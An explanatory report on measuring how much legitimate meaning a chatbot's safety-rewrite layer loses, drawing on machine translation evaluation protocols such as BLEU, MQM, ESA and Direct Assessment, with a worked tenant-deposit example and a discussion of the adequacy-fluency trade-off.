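# Measuring the Meaning Lost When a Safety Layer Rewrites AI Output: What Machine Translation Evaluation Teaches

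## What a safety rewrite is and what it can lose

Many companies that run chatbots place a safety layer between the language model and the user. This software checks each answer against a content policy before anyone reads it. The simplest kind blocks an offending answer and shows a refusal. Other safety layers reword the answer, and the user sees this new version, called a *safety rewrite*, instead of the original. Rewriting can preserve the useful sentences in an answer that also contains a forbidden one. But it can also damage those useful sentences, for example by dropping a date or making a condition vague, and the user cannot notice because they never saw the original.

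Measuring how much meaning a safety rewrite loses means comparing the original text with the rewrite. Machine translation researchers have spent more than twenty years on a closely related question, which is how much of a text's meaning survives when a program translates it. They have scored translations by hand, built programs to do the scoring, and checked those programs against human scores year after year. Research on safety rewriting has no record of that length. But the question translation researchers study is slightly different, and the difference affects almost every number one might want to borrow from their work.

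### From draft to rewrite

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline, which researchers at Microsoft and the company Goodfire built and tested. A language model first writes a *draft* in reply to the user's message. A filter, a program that scores text for harm, then checks the draft. If the score is below a threshold, the user gets the draft as it is. If not, a second model writes a replacement, which may be an answer or a refusal tailored to the request. The same filter checks the replacement once. The user sees it if it passes and a block message if it fails.

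As Hu and colleagues point out, the second check guarantees only that the rewrite satisfies the filter, and the filter can be wrong about what is safe. No step in this pipeline compares the rewrite with the draft to see what was lost. The rewriter ran on only about 4 percent of turns in their public test and just under 10 percent in an internal test that deliberately included many harmful prompts.

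*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which an assessor judges whether a draft is safe and ranks the written policies it seems to break. The rewriter receives the user's request, the draft and the text of those policies. If the assessor rejects the result, the rewriter tries again with the policies still at issue. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the user gets a refusal. From the second attempt on, the rewriter works from its own previous version, so details it dropped the first time are missing from the draft it receives. The assessor accepted about 99 percent of rewrites at the first attempt, so few answers reach a second.

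Safety rewriting comes in four main kinds.

- **Removal of insults** turns a rude sentence into a neutral one with the same content, a task that Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, call toxic-to-neutral rewriting.
- **Correction by a trained editor** uses a separate model, often a small one, that developers have trained to turn unsafe answers into acceptable ones.
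- **Policy-guided rewriting** gives the rewriter the text of the rules that the draft broke.
- **Rewording of every answer** sends all drafts through the rewriter, flagged or not, and so exposes harmless answers to loss as well.

These can overlap. The system of Bei and colleagues is policy-guided, and its rewriter is also a trained editor.

### What translation researchers compare

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) is the main meeting place for research on translation quality. According to WMT's *Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), it began in 2006 as a workshop in New York and became a conference in 2016. It centres on yearly *shared tasks*, of which there were ten in 2025. For each task, the organisers set a problem and release the same test material to everyone, research teams submit their systems' output, and the organisers publish the results side by side.

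Two WMT tasks matter here. In the general translation task, systems translate documents that are new to them and people judge the output, according to WMT's (2026) call for participants. The evaluation task tests programs that score translations. The organisers collect human ratings under protocols such as MQM and ESA, in which annotators mark errors, and compare them with the programs' scores for the same translations. Testing a scoring program this way is called *meta-evaluation*.

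*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the *source* is an Italian sentence that means "We don't speak Italian." The *translation* under test reads "I don't speak Spanish!" and scores 25 percent. A *reference* is a human translation against which the one under test is compared. The example includes none, but its corrected translation, "We don't speak Italian.", could serve as one. The faulty translation has high *fluency*, because it is natural and well-formed English, but its *adequacy*, the extent to which it conveys the meaning of the source, is poor.

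Reference translations cost money, and the way they are produced is changing. In 2025, professional translators wrote them from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced references made by correcting machine output or by synthetic generation, and many language pairs have no human reference at all. References are even scarcer in safety rewriting, since nobody writes a reference rewrite for each live answer.

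### Four families of automatic metric

An *automatic metric* is a program that scores a text's quality without a human reading it. The metrics used at WMT fall into four families.

The oldest metrics count overlap with a reference translation. BLEU counts how many of the translation's word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. chrF does something similar with sequences of characters, so it penalizes a different word ending less. The Italian sentence shows that counting overlap can score a wrong translation above a correct one. If the reference is "We don't speak Italian" and punctuation is ignored, the wrong translation "I don't speak Spanish" shares two of its four words and one of its three word pairs with the reference. The correct paraphrase "Italian is not a language we speak" shares only three of its seven words and no word pairs.

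Embedding metrics are meant to avoid penalizing a rewrite for using synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word in its context, and words with related meanings tend to get similar lists. BERTScore matches each word in one text to the words in the other by how close their embeddings are, and turns the matches into a score. Replacing "apartment" with "flat" then lowers the score only slightly. But replacing "30 days" with "60 days" may also lower it only slightly, because the two phrases appear in similar sentences.

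A third family of metrics is trained on human ratings. COMET-22 uses the source, the translation and a reference to predict the score a person would give, and was trained on ratings from earlier WMT campaigns. MetricX-25 is a version of Gemma 3 12B, an openly available Google model, fine-tuned on public WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. Such metrics can detect distinctions that word counts miss. They also reflect what the raters were asked to judge, and people rating translations treat missing content as a fault.

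The last family is the *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades texts, often with only a written prompt to guide it. For the 2025 evaluation task, Lavie and colleagues ran twelve general-purpose models this way, with a single template and no examples. LLM judges are interesting for safety rewriting because users can write in the prompt, in ordinary words, that certain omissions are wanted, which BLEU's formula doesn't allow.

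Trained metrics and LLM judges can also score a translation against its source without a reference, which researchers call *quality estimation*. For a safety rewrite, the draft is the obvious counterpart of the source.

### Where the two tasks part

A translation should keep all of its source's meaning. A safety rewrite should drop some of it.

Scoring rewrites by their BLEU similarity to the draft rewards copying. The draft and rewrite are in the same language, so a rewriter can copy the draft, keep every forbidden sentence, and get a perfect score. A flawless rewrite scores lower because it changes those sentences. Switching to BERTScore does not help. Removing an insult and removing a deadline both make the rewrite less similar to the draft, and a single similarity score does not distinguish between them.

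Keeping them apart takes some bookkeeping. The scheme that follows is this report's own, although Bei and colleagues drew a similar line when they told their LLM judges to ignore the removal of offending content and to ask only whether the legitimate content survived. Begin by splitting the draft into separate statements, each a single fact or a single piece of advice, and mark each one as permitted or disallowed under the policy. Then look for each statement in the rewrite. Four quantities come out of this:

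- **Intended removal** is the content of the draft that the policy requires the rewrite to drop.
- **Leftover disallowed content** is whatever part of that content the rewrite still conveys.
- **Collateral loss** is permitted content of the draft that the rewrite drops, blurs or distorts.
- **Unwanted additions** are statements in the rewrite that the draft did not contain and that neither the policy nor the user's request calls for.

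The last definition must allow appropriate additions. For example, a rewrite may point the user to a safer alternative when the draft had none.

Collateral loss can then be a number, the weighted share of permitted statements that the rewrite no longer conveys:

*L* = Σ *wᵢ* (1 − *kᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*

The sums run over the permitted statements in the draft. The weight *wᵢ* is how much statement *i* matters, and *kᵢ* is 1 if the rewrite still conveys it and 0 if not. *L* is 0 when the rewrite conveys every permitted statement and 1 when it conveys none. Removing disallowed statements does not affect *L* because the sums leave them out.

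If a draft has no permitted statements, the formula divides by zero, so the score has to be set by convention. Bei and colleagues have their judges give full marks for preservation in that case. This is reasonable for a single answer, where there was nothing to preserve, but it means that even a careless rewriter will score high on preservation if the test set is full of wholly unsafe drafts.

### A tenant asks about a deposit

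In an invented example of the counting, a tenant asks a chatbot how to recover a deposit from a former landlord. The draft answer contains five permitted statements and two disallowed ones. The legal details are also invented.

| | Statement in the draft | Status | In the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days | Permitted | Blurred to "a reasonable time" |
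| 2 | There is an exception if the landlord has sent an itemised list of deductions | Permitted | Missing |
| 3 | Write to the landlord and cite the lease | Permitted | Kept |
| 4 | Keep proof of posting | Permitted | Kept |
| 5 | The small-claims court hears cases up to a certain sum | Permitted | Kept |
| 6 | An insult aimed at the landlord | Disallowed | Removed |
| 7 | The landlord's home address | Disallowed | Removed |

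A safety check would record a complete success here because both disallowed statements are gone. The rewrite may also read more smoothly than the draft. But with equal weights, the collateral loss is 2 of 5, or 0.4. The tenant no longer knows the date the landlord is in breach, or that a list of deductions changes the position.

That 0.4 depends on scoring choices. It counts "a reasonable time" as a full loss because the tenant cannot use it to put a date in a letter. An evaluator who gives half credit for blurred statements gets 1.5 of 5, or 0.3. One who considers the deadline three times as important as any other statement gets 4 of 7, or about 0.57. One who reads the deadline and its exception as a single statement finds 1 loss among 4, or 0.25. None of these choices is absurd, so a comparison between two safety layers is of little use unless the rules for splitting, weighting and partial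 credit were set before anyone looked at the rewrites.

Additions need a separate count. If the rewrite had also told the tenant to hire a lawyer before writing any letter, *L* would still be 0.4, because the formula covers only what the draft contained.

### Cost compared with what?

Collateral loss describes the text, but the people who run a safety layer usually want to know its *helpfulness loss*, or how much less useful the layer makes answers. Measuring this requires a point of comparison, and the three candidates give quite different figures for the same rewrite.

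One baseline is the draft, which is the natural choice for measuring what the safety layer did to the model's output. Hu and colleagues include a pipeline with no moderation as a reference for this reason, though they do not recommend deploying it. However, comparing against the draft can count intended removals as losses. The landlord's home address would have helped the tenant post the letter, so removing it is a real loss to the tenant even though the policy requires it. The measured loss can also be negative. Hu and colleagues count a harmful answer as not useful at all, so a rewriter that turns harmful answers into safe and relevant ones can score higher than the unmoderated model. A filter that only blocks answers can never do so.

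Another baseline is a refusal, which the tenant would have received from a safety layer that blocks. The rewrite is clearly better than a refusal because it keeps three of the original statements. This comparison is fair when the real choice is between blocking and rewriting, but almost any rewrite with a usable sentence will do better than a refusal.

The most demanding comparison is between the rewrite and the best answer the policy allows. This comparison excludes losses that the policy makes unavoidable and counts all others against the safety layer. The best allowed answer may be better than the draft with its forbidden parts removed. For the tenant, it might add that the lease gives an address for formal notices, which the tenant could use instead of the home address without exposing anyone. If we crudely measured usefulness by the number of permitted statements, the rewrite would be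 2 statements worse than the draft, 3 better than a refusal and 3 worse than the best allowed answer.

Bei and colleagues use two of these standards. Their judges score how well the rewrite preserves the draft's information, but they score helpfulness against the user's request and reserve the top mark for the best safe help that is feasible. The judge has to work out what that help would be. Alternatively, a person could write the ideal answer, which would give safety rewriting something close to a reference translation, at a similar cost.

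## How translation researchers ask people to judge meaning

To apply the formula for collateral loss, someone must decide whether the rewrite still conveys each statement in the draft. Translation researchers ask annotators to make similar judgments. They have changed their procedure several times since 2006, usually because annotators disagreed with one another, took too long or overlooked errors. WMT has used six main protocols.

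| Protocol | Years at WMT | On the annotator's screen | The annotator's task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy and fluency scales | 2006–2007 | A source sentence, a reference and up to five translations | Give each translation two marks from 1 to 5 | Average mark, adjusted for strict and lenient judges |
| Relative ranking | 2007–2016 | The same | Put the translations in order, with ties allowed | How often a system beats the others |
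| Direct Assessment | From 2016 | One translation, with either a reference or the source | Set a slider between 0 and 100 | Average, after adjusting for each annotator's habits |
| MQM | From 2021 | A source document and one translation | Mark every error, with its type and severity | Weighted sum of the errors |
| ESA | From 2024 | A source document and one translation | Mark errors as minor or major, then give 0 to 100 | Average of the 0 to 100 scores |
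| Contrastive ESA | 2026 | A source document and several translations | The same as ESA, for each translation | The same as ESA |

MQM overlaps with the other methods because it serves a different purpose. WMT uses MQM mainly to test automatic metrics, and used Direct Assessment and later ESA to rank the translation systems.

### Five-point scales and rankings

Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, used volunteer judges, most of them researchers with a system in the competition. The judges rated adequacy on a scale where 5 meant that the translation conveyed all the meaning, 4 most of it, 3 much, 2 little and 1 none. They rated fluency on a scale from "flawless English" down to "incomprehensible". They had no further instructions and interpreted the labels very differently. The strictest judge's adequacy marks averaged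 2.56 and the most generous judge's 4.13.

Koehn and Monz corrected for this by shifting each judge's marks so that they averaged 3. A 4 from the most generous judge became 2.87, and a 4 from the strictest became 4.44. The correction is fair only if the judges saw translations of about the same quality. Koehn and Monz also noticed that judges who saw five translations at once used the marks to rank them. A judge might give a 4 to a slightly flawed translation beside a perfect one, or to the least bad of five muddled ones. So Koehn and Monz also subtracted each judge's average mark for that sentence, which leaves only how a translation compares with the others the judge saw.

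If judges were ranking anyway, the organisers could simply ask for rankings. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried both and measured agreement with the kappa coefficient:

*κ* = (*P(A)* − *P(E)*) / (1 − *P(E)*)

*P(A)* is how often two judges give the same answer, and *P(E)* is how often they would do so by chance. Two judges gave the same adequacy mark 38 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance, so *κ* was about 0.23. Ranking whole sentences gave a *κ* of 0.37 and took judges 20 seconds per sentence instead of 26.

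Judges agreed most, at 0.54, when they ranked translations of a short highlighted phrase, which took them 11 seconds. This somewhat supports checking a safety rewrite statement by statement, although the judges were comparing translations with each other and did not have to decide whether any of them kept the original meaning.

In *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008) dropped the two scales because they found them slow and inconsistent. Ranking remained WMT's official method until 2016. Rankings show which text is better but not how good any of them is, so they can't measure how much meaning a rewrite loses. The best of five rewrites of the tenant's answer may still leave out the deadline.

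### Direct Assessment and the claim of human parity

Direct Assessment brought back absolute scores. An annotator sees one translation at a time and sets a slider between 0 and 100, based mainly on how well it conveys the meaning. WMT tried it alongside ranking in 2016. *Direct Assessment* (Graham, 2016), a presentation at that year's conference, reported that the two methods largely agreed about which systems were better. It estimated that Direct Assessment might need about 2.5 hours of annotation per system, compared with about 8 for ranking. WMT made Direct Assessment its official method in 2017.

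The organisers then standardise the scores to correct for annotators who are strict or who use only the top of the slider. They subtract the annotator's average from each score and divide the result by the annotator's standard deviation, a measure of how widely that annotator's scores spread. They rank the systems by the average of these adjusted scores. Standardising doesn't help with errors the annotators failed to notice, and a single number doesn't show which errors they did notice.

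That weakness was at the centre of a dispute in 2018. Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Bilingual crowd workers had rated its output against the source by Direct Assessment, and their ratings showed no significant difference between the system and a professional translator. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, questioned three parts of this design:

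- **The raters.** The studies that supported using crowd workers had tested them on older and worse translation systems.
- **The context.** Raters who see single sentences cannot notice errors that only appear across sentences, such as a name that changes halfway through an article.
- **The human translations.** A comparison with people depends on how good the human translations are and how they came about.

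Several later studies supported these objections, finding that professional translators could tell human from machine translations where crowd workers could not. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) is the largest of them. Raters could easily miss differences between safety rewrites and drafts too. If they find no difference, it may be because nothing was lost or because they did not look closely enough.

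### Marking errors with MQM

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) came out of two European Union research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. Annotators highlight each error, choose a category for it, such as omission or grammar, and rate its severity, rather than giving the translation an overall mark. For an omission, they highlight the part of the source text that the translation left out.

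MQM is a general framework that each user adapts, and Freitag and colleagues proposed the version that became standard at WMT. They define a major error as one that may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in an important part of the text. A minor error is noticeable but loses no meaning. Each major error adds 5 penalty points and each minor error adds 1, except for minor punctuation errors, which add 0.1. A segment (one or more sentences) gets 25 points if it is too garbled to identify individual errors. Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, so the total cannot exceed 25. The segment's score is the average over its annotators, and many researchers write it as a negative number.

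Freitag and colleagues weighted a major error five times as heavily as a minor one because, of the weights from 1 to 10 they tried for major errors, 5 gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. They didn't choose it to reflect how much harm each kind of error does, so someone measuring harm to users would have to set the weights again.

### Professionals re-judge WMT 2020

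Freitag and colleagues took 1,418 English-to-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments from WMT 2020. For each language pair, they compared ten sets of translations, including two or three by people. Six professional translators per language pair annotated the translations under MQM with the whole document in view, and three of the six annotated each segment. Six other professionals, as well as crowd workers, rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, WMT's own ratings came from crowd workers who compared the output with a human reference, without using the source. For English to German, they came from a mix of researchers and translators who compared the output with the source.

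The rankings changed a great deal. These four translations moved the most or show the pattern best:

| Translation | WMT 2020 rating | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, a human translation reworded by linguists | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese–English, a human translation | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Chinese–English, the THUNLP system | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |
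| Chinese–English, the DiDi_NLP system | 2nd | 9th | 9th | 9th |

WMT's crowd workers rated nine of the ten Chinese–English translations and ranked a professional human translation last. Under MQM, every human translation beat every machine translation. The two ordinary human translations into German lost 0.75 and 0.91 points per segment, while the best system lost 2.02. For Chinese to English, WMT's ranking was negatively correlated with MQM's. Many automatic metrics agreed with the professional MQM raters better than WMT's human ratings did.

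The two middle columns are the most useful for anyone designing a new evaluation. Both use the same scale, and the main difference is who did the rating, although the professionals also gave three ratings per segment and the crowd workers one. Professionals on the simple scale reached nearly the same ranking as professionals using MQM, so most of the improvement seems to come from the annotators and not from marking errors. Marking errors does separate systems of similar quality and leave a record of what went wrong. It may also make raters fairer to free or unusual phrasing, which a good safety rewrite may use. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check, and that having to point to an error discourages people from penalizing a text just because it is phrased freely.

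The error counts also show that translation research has had to deal with relatively few omissions. They made up 3.6 percent of errors from English to German and 8.6 percent from Chinese to English, while mistranslations were far more common. The purpose of safety rewriting is to remove text, so omissions are likely to be the main type of damage there.

### Error Span Annotation

MQM needs trained annotators, who are expensive and, for some languages, unavailable. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper protocol called ESA. Annotators highlight errors and mark them as minor or major, without choosing a category, and then give the segment a score from 0 to 100. They can highlight only text in the translation, so they mark missing content with a special tag. Because annotators mark the errors first, they can see them when they choose the score.

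The official ESA score is the score the annotator gives, not a count of the marked errors. Kocmi and colleagues point out that an error count grows with the length of the text. A segment with two major errors scores −10, and two copies of that segment together score −20, though the translation is no worse. One mistake may also affect several words, which annotators then mark separately.

A test of ESA on English to German translations from WMT 2023 compared it with WMT's own MQM annotations. ESA put 94.9 percent of system pairs in the same order as those annotations did, and a fresh round of MQM matched them equally often. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Scores computed from the ESA marks alone did worse than the annotators' own scores.

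As a quality check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86 percent of cases, but they highlighted the random words in only 56 percent. MQM annotators highlighted them in 76 percent. So ESA annotators often lower the score without marking the error. That is acceptable for comparing systems, but a safety team needs the highlights to see which statements its rewriter drops.

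### More time and better-qualified annotators

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) studied how much annotators miss when they spend only 34 seconds comparing two paragraphs. They recruited 13 professional translators through editing tests and interviews and gave them eight Russian versions of 497 English segments from WMT 2024, one by a person and seven by top-rated systems. The translators worked without time pressure under a new protocol, RATE, in which annotators choose from about ten error types, grade severity from 1 to 5 and score accuracy and fluency separately. A second group, native Russian speakers with advanced English but not necessarily any translation experience, annotated the same material with ESA.

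| | WMT's ESA annotators | Second group, ESA | Professionals, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |

The professionals caught 90 percent of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had caught only 21 percent of those the professionals marked. The 90 percent figure is somewhat inflated, because segments in which WMT's annotators marked nothing count as fully covered, and people who highlight a lot of text will overlap with others partly by luck. Without an independent list of true errors, some of the professionals' extra marks may also be matters of taste, though a gap this wide is hard to explain by taste alone.

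Popov and colleagues changed the annotators, the time and the protocol together, so we cannot tell from comparing RATE with WMT's annotations how much RATE itself contributed. The second group is more informative because it used nearly the same protocol as WMT's annotators. It marked five times as many errors, which again suggests that the people and the time they take matter more than the protocol.

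Popov and colleagues gave omissions their own category because readers can often see that a passage is vague or untranslated but have no way of noticing that something is missing. The tenant is in the same position. The number of omissions in a segment had almost no relation to its accuracy score, with a rank correlation of −0.02, compared with −0.62 for mistranslations. Omissions were rare, at about one in every six segments, which may partly explain the weak correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on an overall score to reflect missing content.

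The study also adds newer results to the dispute over whether machine translation matches human translation. Two systems scored higher than the human translation for accuracy, but the human translation still scored highest for fluency.

### Several translations at once

The newest protocol, described in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026), shows annotators several translations of the same document side by side. This returns to a 2006 WMT practice, in which judges saw five translations together. Annotators mark the errors in each translation, then score it in steps of 5. The guidelines describe what each score range means, so that the scores don't become mere rankings. For example, 45 to 60 is for a text that conveys the main ideas but has noticeable inaccuracies or omissions and needs substantial revision.

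Professional translators tested the method on 97 segments translated from English into Japanese. A small trial compared ordinary ESA with the new guidelines while still showing one translation at a time. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, but the work took slightly longer, 167 seconds per segment instead of 151. A larger trial used ten sets of translations and varied how many appeared together:

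| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two annotators | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at once, which cut annotation time by 31 percent compared with showing one. Both conditions used the new protocol, so the figure does not measure a saving over ordinary ESA. Annotators also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, so part of the saving may come from less thorough marking.

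Every system's average score was 5 to 11 points higher with two translations on screen than with one. The order of the systems stayed much the same, but an 80 from one layout is not comparable to an 80 from another. A good translation can also make its neighbours look worse, but this effect was smaller, about half a point on average.

WMT announced that its 2026 campaign will use contrastive human evaluation, with the exact protocol, based on ESA, to be announced later. Under another new rule, systems receive instructions with each text, such as to use a formal style or a given glossary, and ignoring them counts as a translation error. Annotators of safety rewrites would have a very similar task, because they would also have to judge a text against both its source and a set of instructions.

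### How far annotators agree

The studies measure agreement in different ways, so their figures do not form a single trend, but all of them show a lot of disagreement about individual texts. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the points professionals took off per English–German segment ranged from 1.69 for the most lenient to 2.45 for the strictest, although each had a similar mix of work. For Chinese to English, the range was 3.50 to 6.27. Popov and colleagues found that when two people used ESA on the same segment, 59 percent of the errors they marked overlapped.

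Annotators do not reliably agree with their own earlier judgments. Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to repeat their work after two months, and only 29 percent of the errors overlapped with ones the same person had marked before. The researchers report that ESA annotators were more consistent than MQM annotators. This holds for most of their measures, but when the same people repeated their work, one of the two correlations between old and new scores was lower for ESA.

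Averages over many texts are much steadier because individual quirks partly cancel out. ESA and MQM could therefore order 94.9 percent of system pairs the same way even though their annotators marked quite different errors.

The absolute number of errors can depend heavily on who marks them. On the same 2023 translations, WMT's MQM annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the professionals whom Kocmi and colleagues hired for their own round of MQM marked 0.53. Averaging over more texts would not close that gap. If annotators of safety rewrites vary as much, a company could report a collateral loss several times higher or lower just by hiring different people. Comparing two safety layers is therefore safer than quoting a loss for one, provided the same people judge both.

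### The tenant's answer under MQM

We can score the tenant's answer with MQM by treating the draft as the source and the rewrite as the translation. The missing exception for landlords who send an itemised list is a major omission, which takes off 5 points. Annotators might call the blurred deadline minor and take off 1 point if they see "a reasonable time" as loose wording, or call it major and take off 5 if they notice that the tenant can no longer work out the date. The total is therefore −6 or −10. The major rating fits the definitions better, since a minor error is supposed to involve no loss of meaning.

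If the annotator hasn't been told which removals the policy requires, they could also deduct up to 5 points each for the missing insult and the landlord's missing address. The total could then fall as low as −16 or −20, with up to 10 of those points deducted for removals the safety layer was meant to make. As with BLEU, copying the draft unchanged would earn a perfect score, which here is 0.

The totals also don't reflect how many permitted statements the draft contained, so a rewrite would score the same −10 if there had been fifty. One remedy is to divide by the largest possible deduction, which is 25 for five permitted statements at 5 points each. Then −10 becomes 0.4, the same as the collateral loss with equal weights, and −6 becomes 0.24. The limit of five errors per segment causes a similar problem in long answers. If annotators treat a whole answer as one segment, a rewrite that drops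 five important statements scores no better than one that drops twelve.

### What annotators of safety rewrites need

Annotators need to see the draft. Without it, they can judge whether a rewrite is fluent and sounds helpful, but they cannot tell what is missing. They should highlight losses in the draft itself, as MQM annotators do in the source text, because a general tag for missing text does not record which statement disappeared.

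Annotators also need a list of the intended removals for each draft. It is better to have people who know the policy mark the disallowed statements before anyone has seen a rewrite. A separate group can then judge the losses. Giving that group the policy and letting them decide what should be removed would be simpler, but disagreements about the policy would then look like disagreements about meaning.

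The evidence for using skilled annotators is strong in translation, but it is less clear what skill means when comparing a draft with a rewrite in the same language. This requires no translator, and ordinary careful readers may do better at it than crowd workers did with translations. However, annotators need to know which details matter. Someone who has never dealt with a tenancy dispute may mark the loss of the exception about itemised deductions as minor. For medical, legal or financial answers, the annotators should probably know the field. They should also have minutes rather than seconds to judge each answer.

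It is harder to decide whether annotators should see the user's question, which helps them judge how much a loss matters. If the tenant had asked only where to send a letter, losing the deadline would be a small fault, but an annotator who saw only the draft and the rewrite couldn't know that. Translation researchers learned from the parity dispute that raters miss errors when context is hidden from them.

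But annotators who have read the question may grade the rewrite as an answer, excuse the loss of anything that seems irrelevant, or mark the rewrite down for lacking advice that the draft never gave. These judgments about helpfulness are worth collecting, but they would make the measure of what the safety layer removed less accurate.

Annotators could do the two jobs in order, first comparing the draft with the rewrite and marking every permitted statement that is missing or changed. They would see the question only after that, and would then decide how severe each loss is for this user and give an overall score. The first step supplies the values of *kᵢ* in the formula for collateral loss, and the second supplies the weights *wᵢ*. ESA already has annotators mark errors before they give a score, so this would need only a small change to existing software. Nobody has yet shown that it works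 for safety rewrites, so a trial in which half the annotators see the question from the start would be worthwhile.

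## Why one score cannot hold both adequacy and fluency

An ESA score and an MQM total each combine adequacy and fluency in one number, which is a problem when one improves at the other's expense. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) argues that, beyond some point, a translation system can become more accurate only by sounding less natural, and vice versa. The paper's "accuracy" corresponds roughly to adequacy and its "naturalness" to fluency, although it defines naturalness for a system's whole output and not for single sentences.

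The argument comes from research on images. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) studied programs that restore blurred or noisy pictures. It compared *distortion*, the average difference between the restored picture and the original, with how easily someone could tell the program's pictures from real ones. A blurred picture could have come from several sharp originals. If distortion is the squared error, the guess that minimises it is the average of those originals, which is itself blurry. Blau and Michaeli proved that switching to another measure of distortion does not remove the problem.

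### The trade-off in one pronoun

Translation has similar cases. The Finnish pronoun *hän* can mean "he" or "she". Suppose *hän* refers to a man in 60 percent of a set of sentences, and nothing in the text shows which ones. A system that always writes "he" makes the fewest mistakes, but natural English about these people would use "she" 40 percent of the time. To match that mix, the system would have to write "she" in a random 40 percent of the sentences, and it would then make more mistakes.

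| How often the system writes "she" | Distance from natural text | Wrong pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.4 | 40% |
| 20% of the time | 0.2 | 44% |
| 40% of the time | 0 | 48% |

The distance is the gap between the system's share of "she" and the natural share. It determines how well a judge could tell the system's sentences from natural ones. If a judge sees one sentence that is equally likely to be either, the best possible judge is right 50 percent of the time at a distance of 0, which is no better than guessing, and 70 percent of the time at a distance of 0.4.

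The general formula is

*δ(P)* = min *E*[Δ(*x*, *y*, *ŷ*)], over all systems with *D*(*Q*, *R*) ≤ *P*

The source is *x*, the reference translation is *y*, and the system's translation is *ŷ*. Δ is the distortion, or how much of the meaning *ŷ* gets wrong, and *E* is the average over texts. *Q* describes how often the system produces each possible text, *R* describes how often each occurs in natural writing, and *D* is the distance between *Q* and *R*. *δ(P)* is the smallest average distortion any system can achieve if its output as a whole must stay within distance *P* of natural text. For the pronouns, *δ(P)* is 0.48 − 0.2*P* until *P* reaches 0.4, and 0.40 after that.

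Raising *P* allows more systems, so the smallest loss can never go up. The curve is also convex for the usual measures of distance. This is because a system that tosses a coin for each text to choose between two other systems has the average of their losses and at most the average of their distances from natural text. Convexity makes the trade-off steepest at the extremes, where a small gain in one quality can greatly reduce the other.

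These two properties do not prove a conflict, because a flat line also has them. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception-Classification Tradeoff* (2023) separates such "simple" trade-offs from strict ones, in which improving one quality must worsen another. The conflict would vanish only if the output of the most accurate system matched natural text exactly. Flamich and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because what counts as natural English should not depend on the source language.

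They also prove a version in which *R* is the distribution of human translations. If a source text can have more than one valid translation, an accuracy metric may happen to favour a perfectly natural system on one body of text, but it will not on some slightly different one.

Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The translation "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that fact but sounds odd.

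### How far real translations bear this out

To estimate the curve, Flamich and colleagues had a language model write 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in a WMT 2024 test set. For each sentence, they picked the translation with the best weighted sum of an accuracy score and a naturalness score, then repeated this with different weights. The curve had the predicted shape. But this method gives that shape for almost any pool of translations, so the experiment is better evidence of the size of the trade-off than of its existence.

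They also split the human MQM scores of WMT 2024 systems into adequacy and fluency errors. The two qualities improved together among weaker systems, but among the best, higher adequacy tended to come with lower fluency, most clearly from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. Part of this is unavoidable, because if no top system beats another on both qualities, being better on one means being worse on the other. Still, if the conflict were negligible, one system would have led on both.

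### Why whole test sets hide the conflict

Many researchers had concluded that adequacy and fluency go together and that annotators can hardly tell them apart, which is one reason WMT merged them into a single score. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) found that human adequacy and fluency ratings in WMT data had a correlation of 0.39 across all translations, but that most correlations were negative among translations of the same source segment. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole dataset disappears or reverses within its parts. Adequacy and fluency can therefore go together overall and still trade off among translations of the same segment.

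Invented scores for nine translations show how this happens. Each cell gives adequacy, then fluency.

| Source sentence | Literal translation | In between | Free translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95, 88 | 92, 91 | 89, 94 |
| Average | 75, 68 | 72, 71 | 69, 74 |
| Hard | 55, 48 | 52, 51 | 49, 54 |

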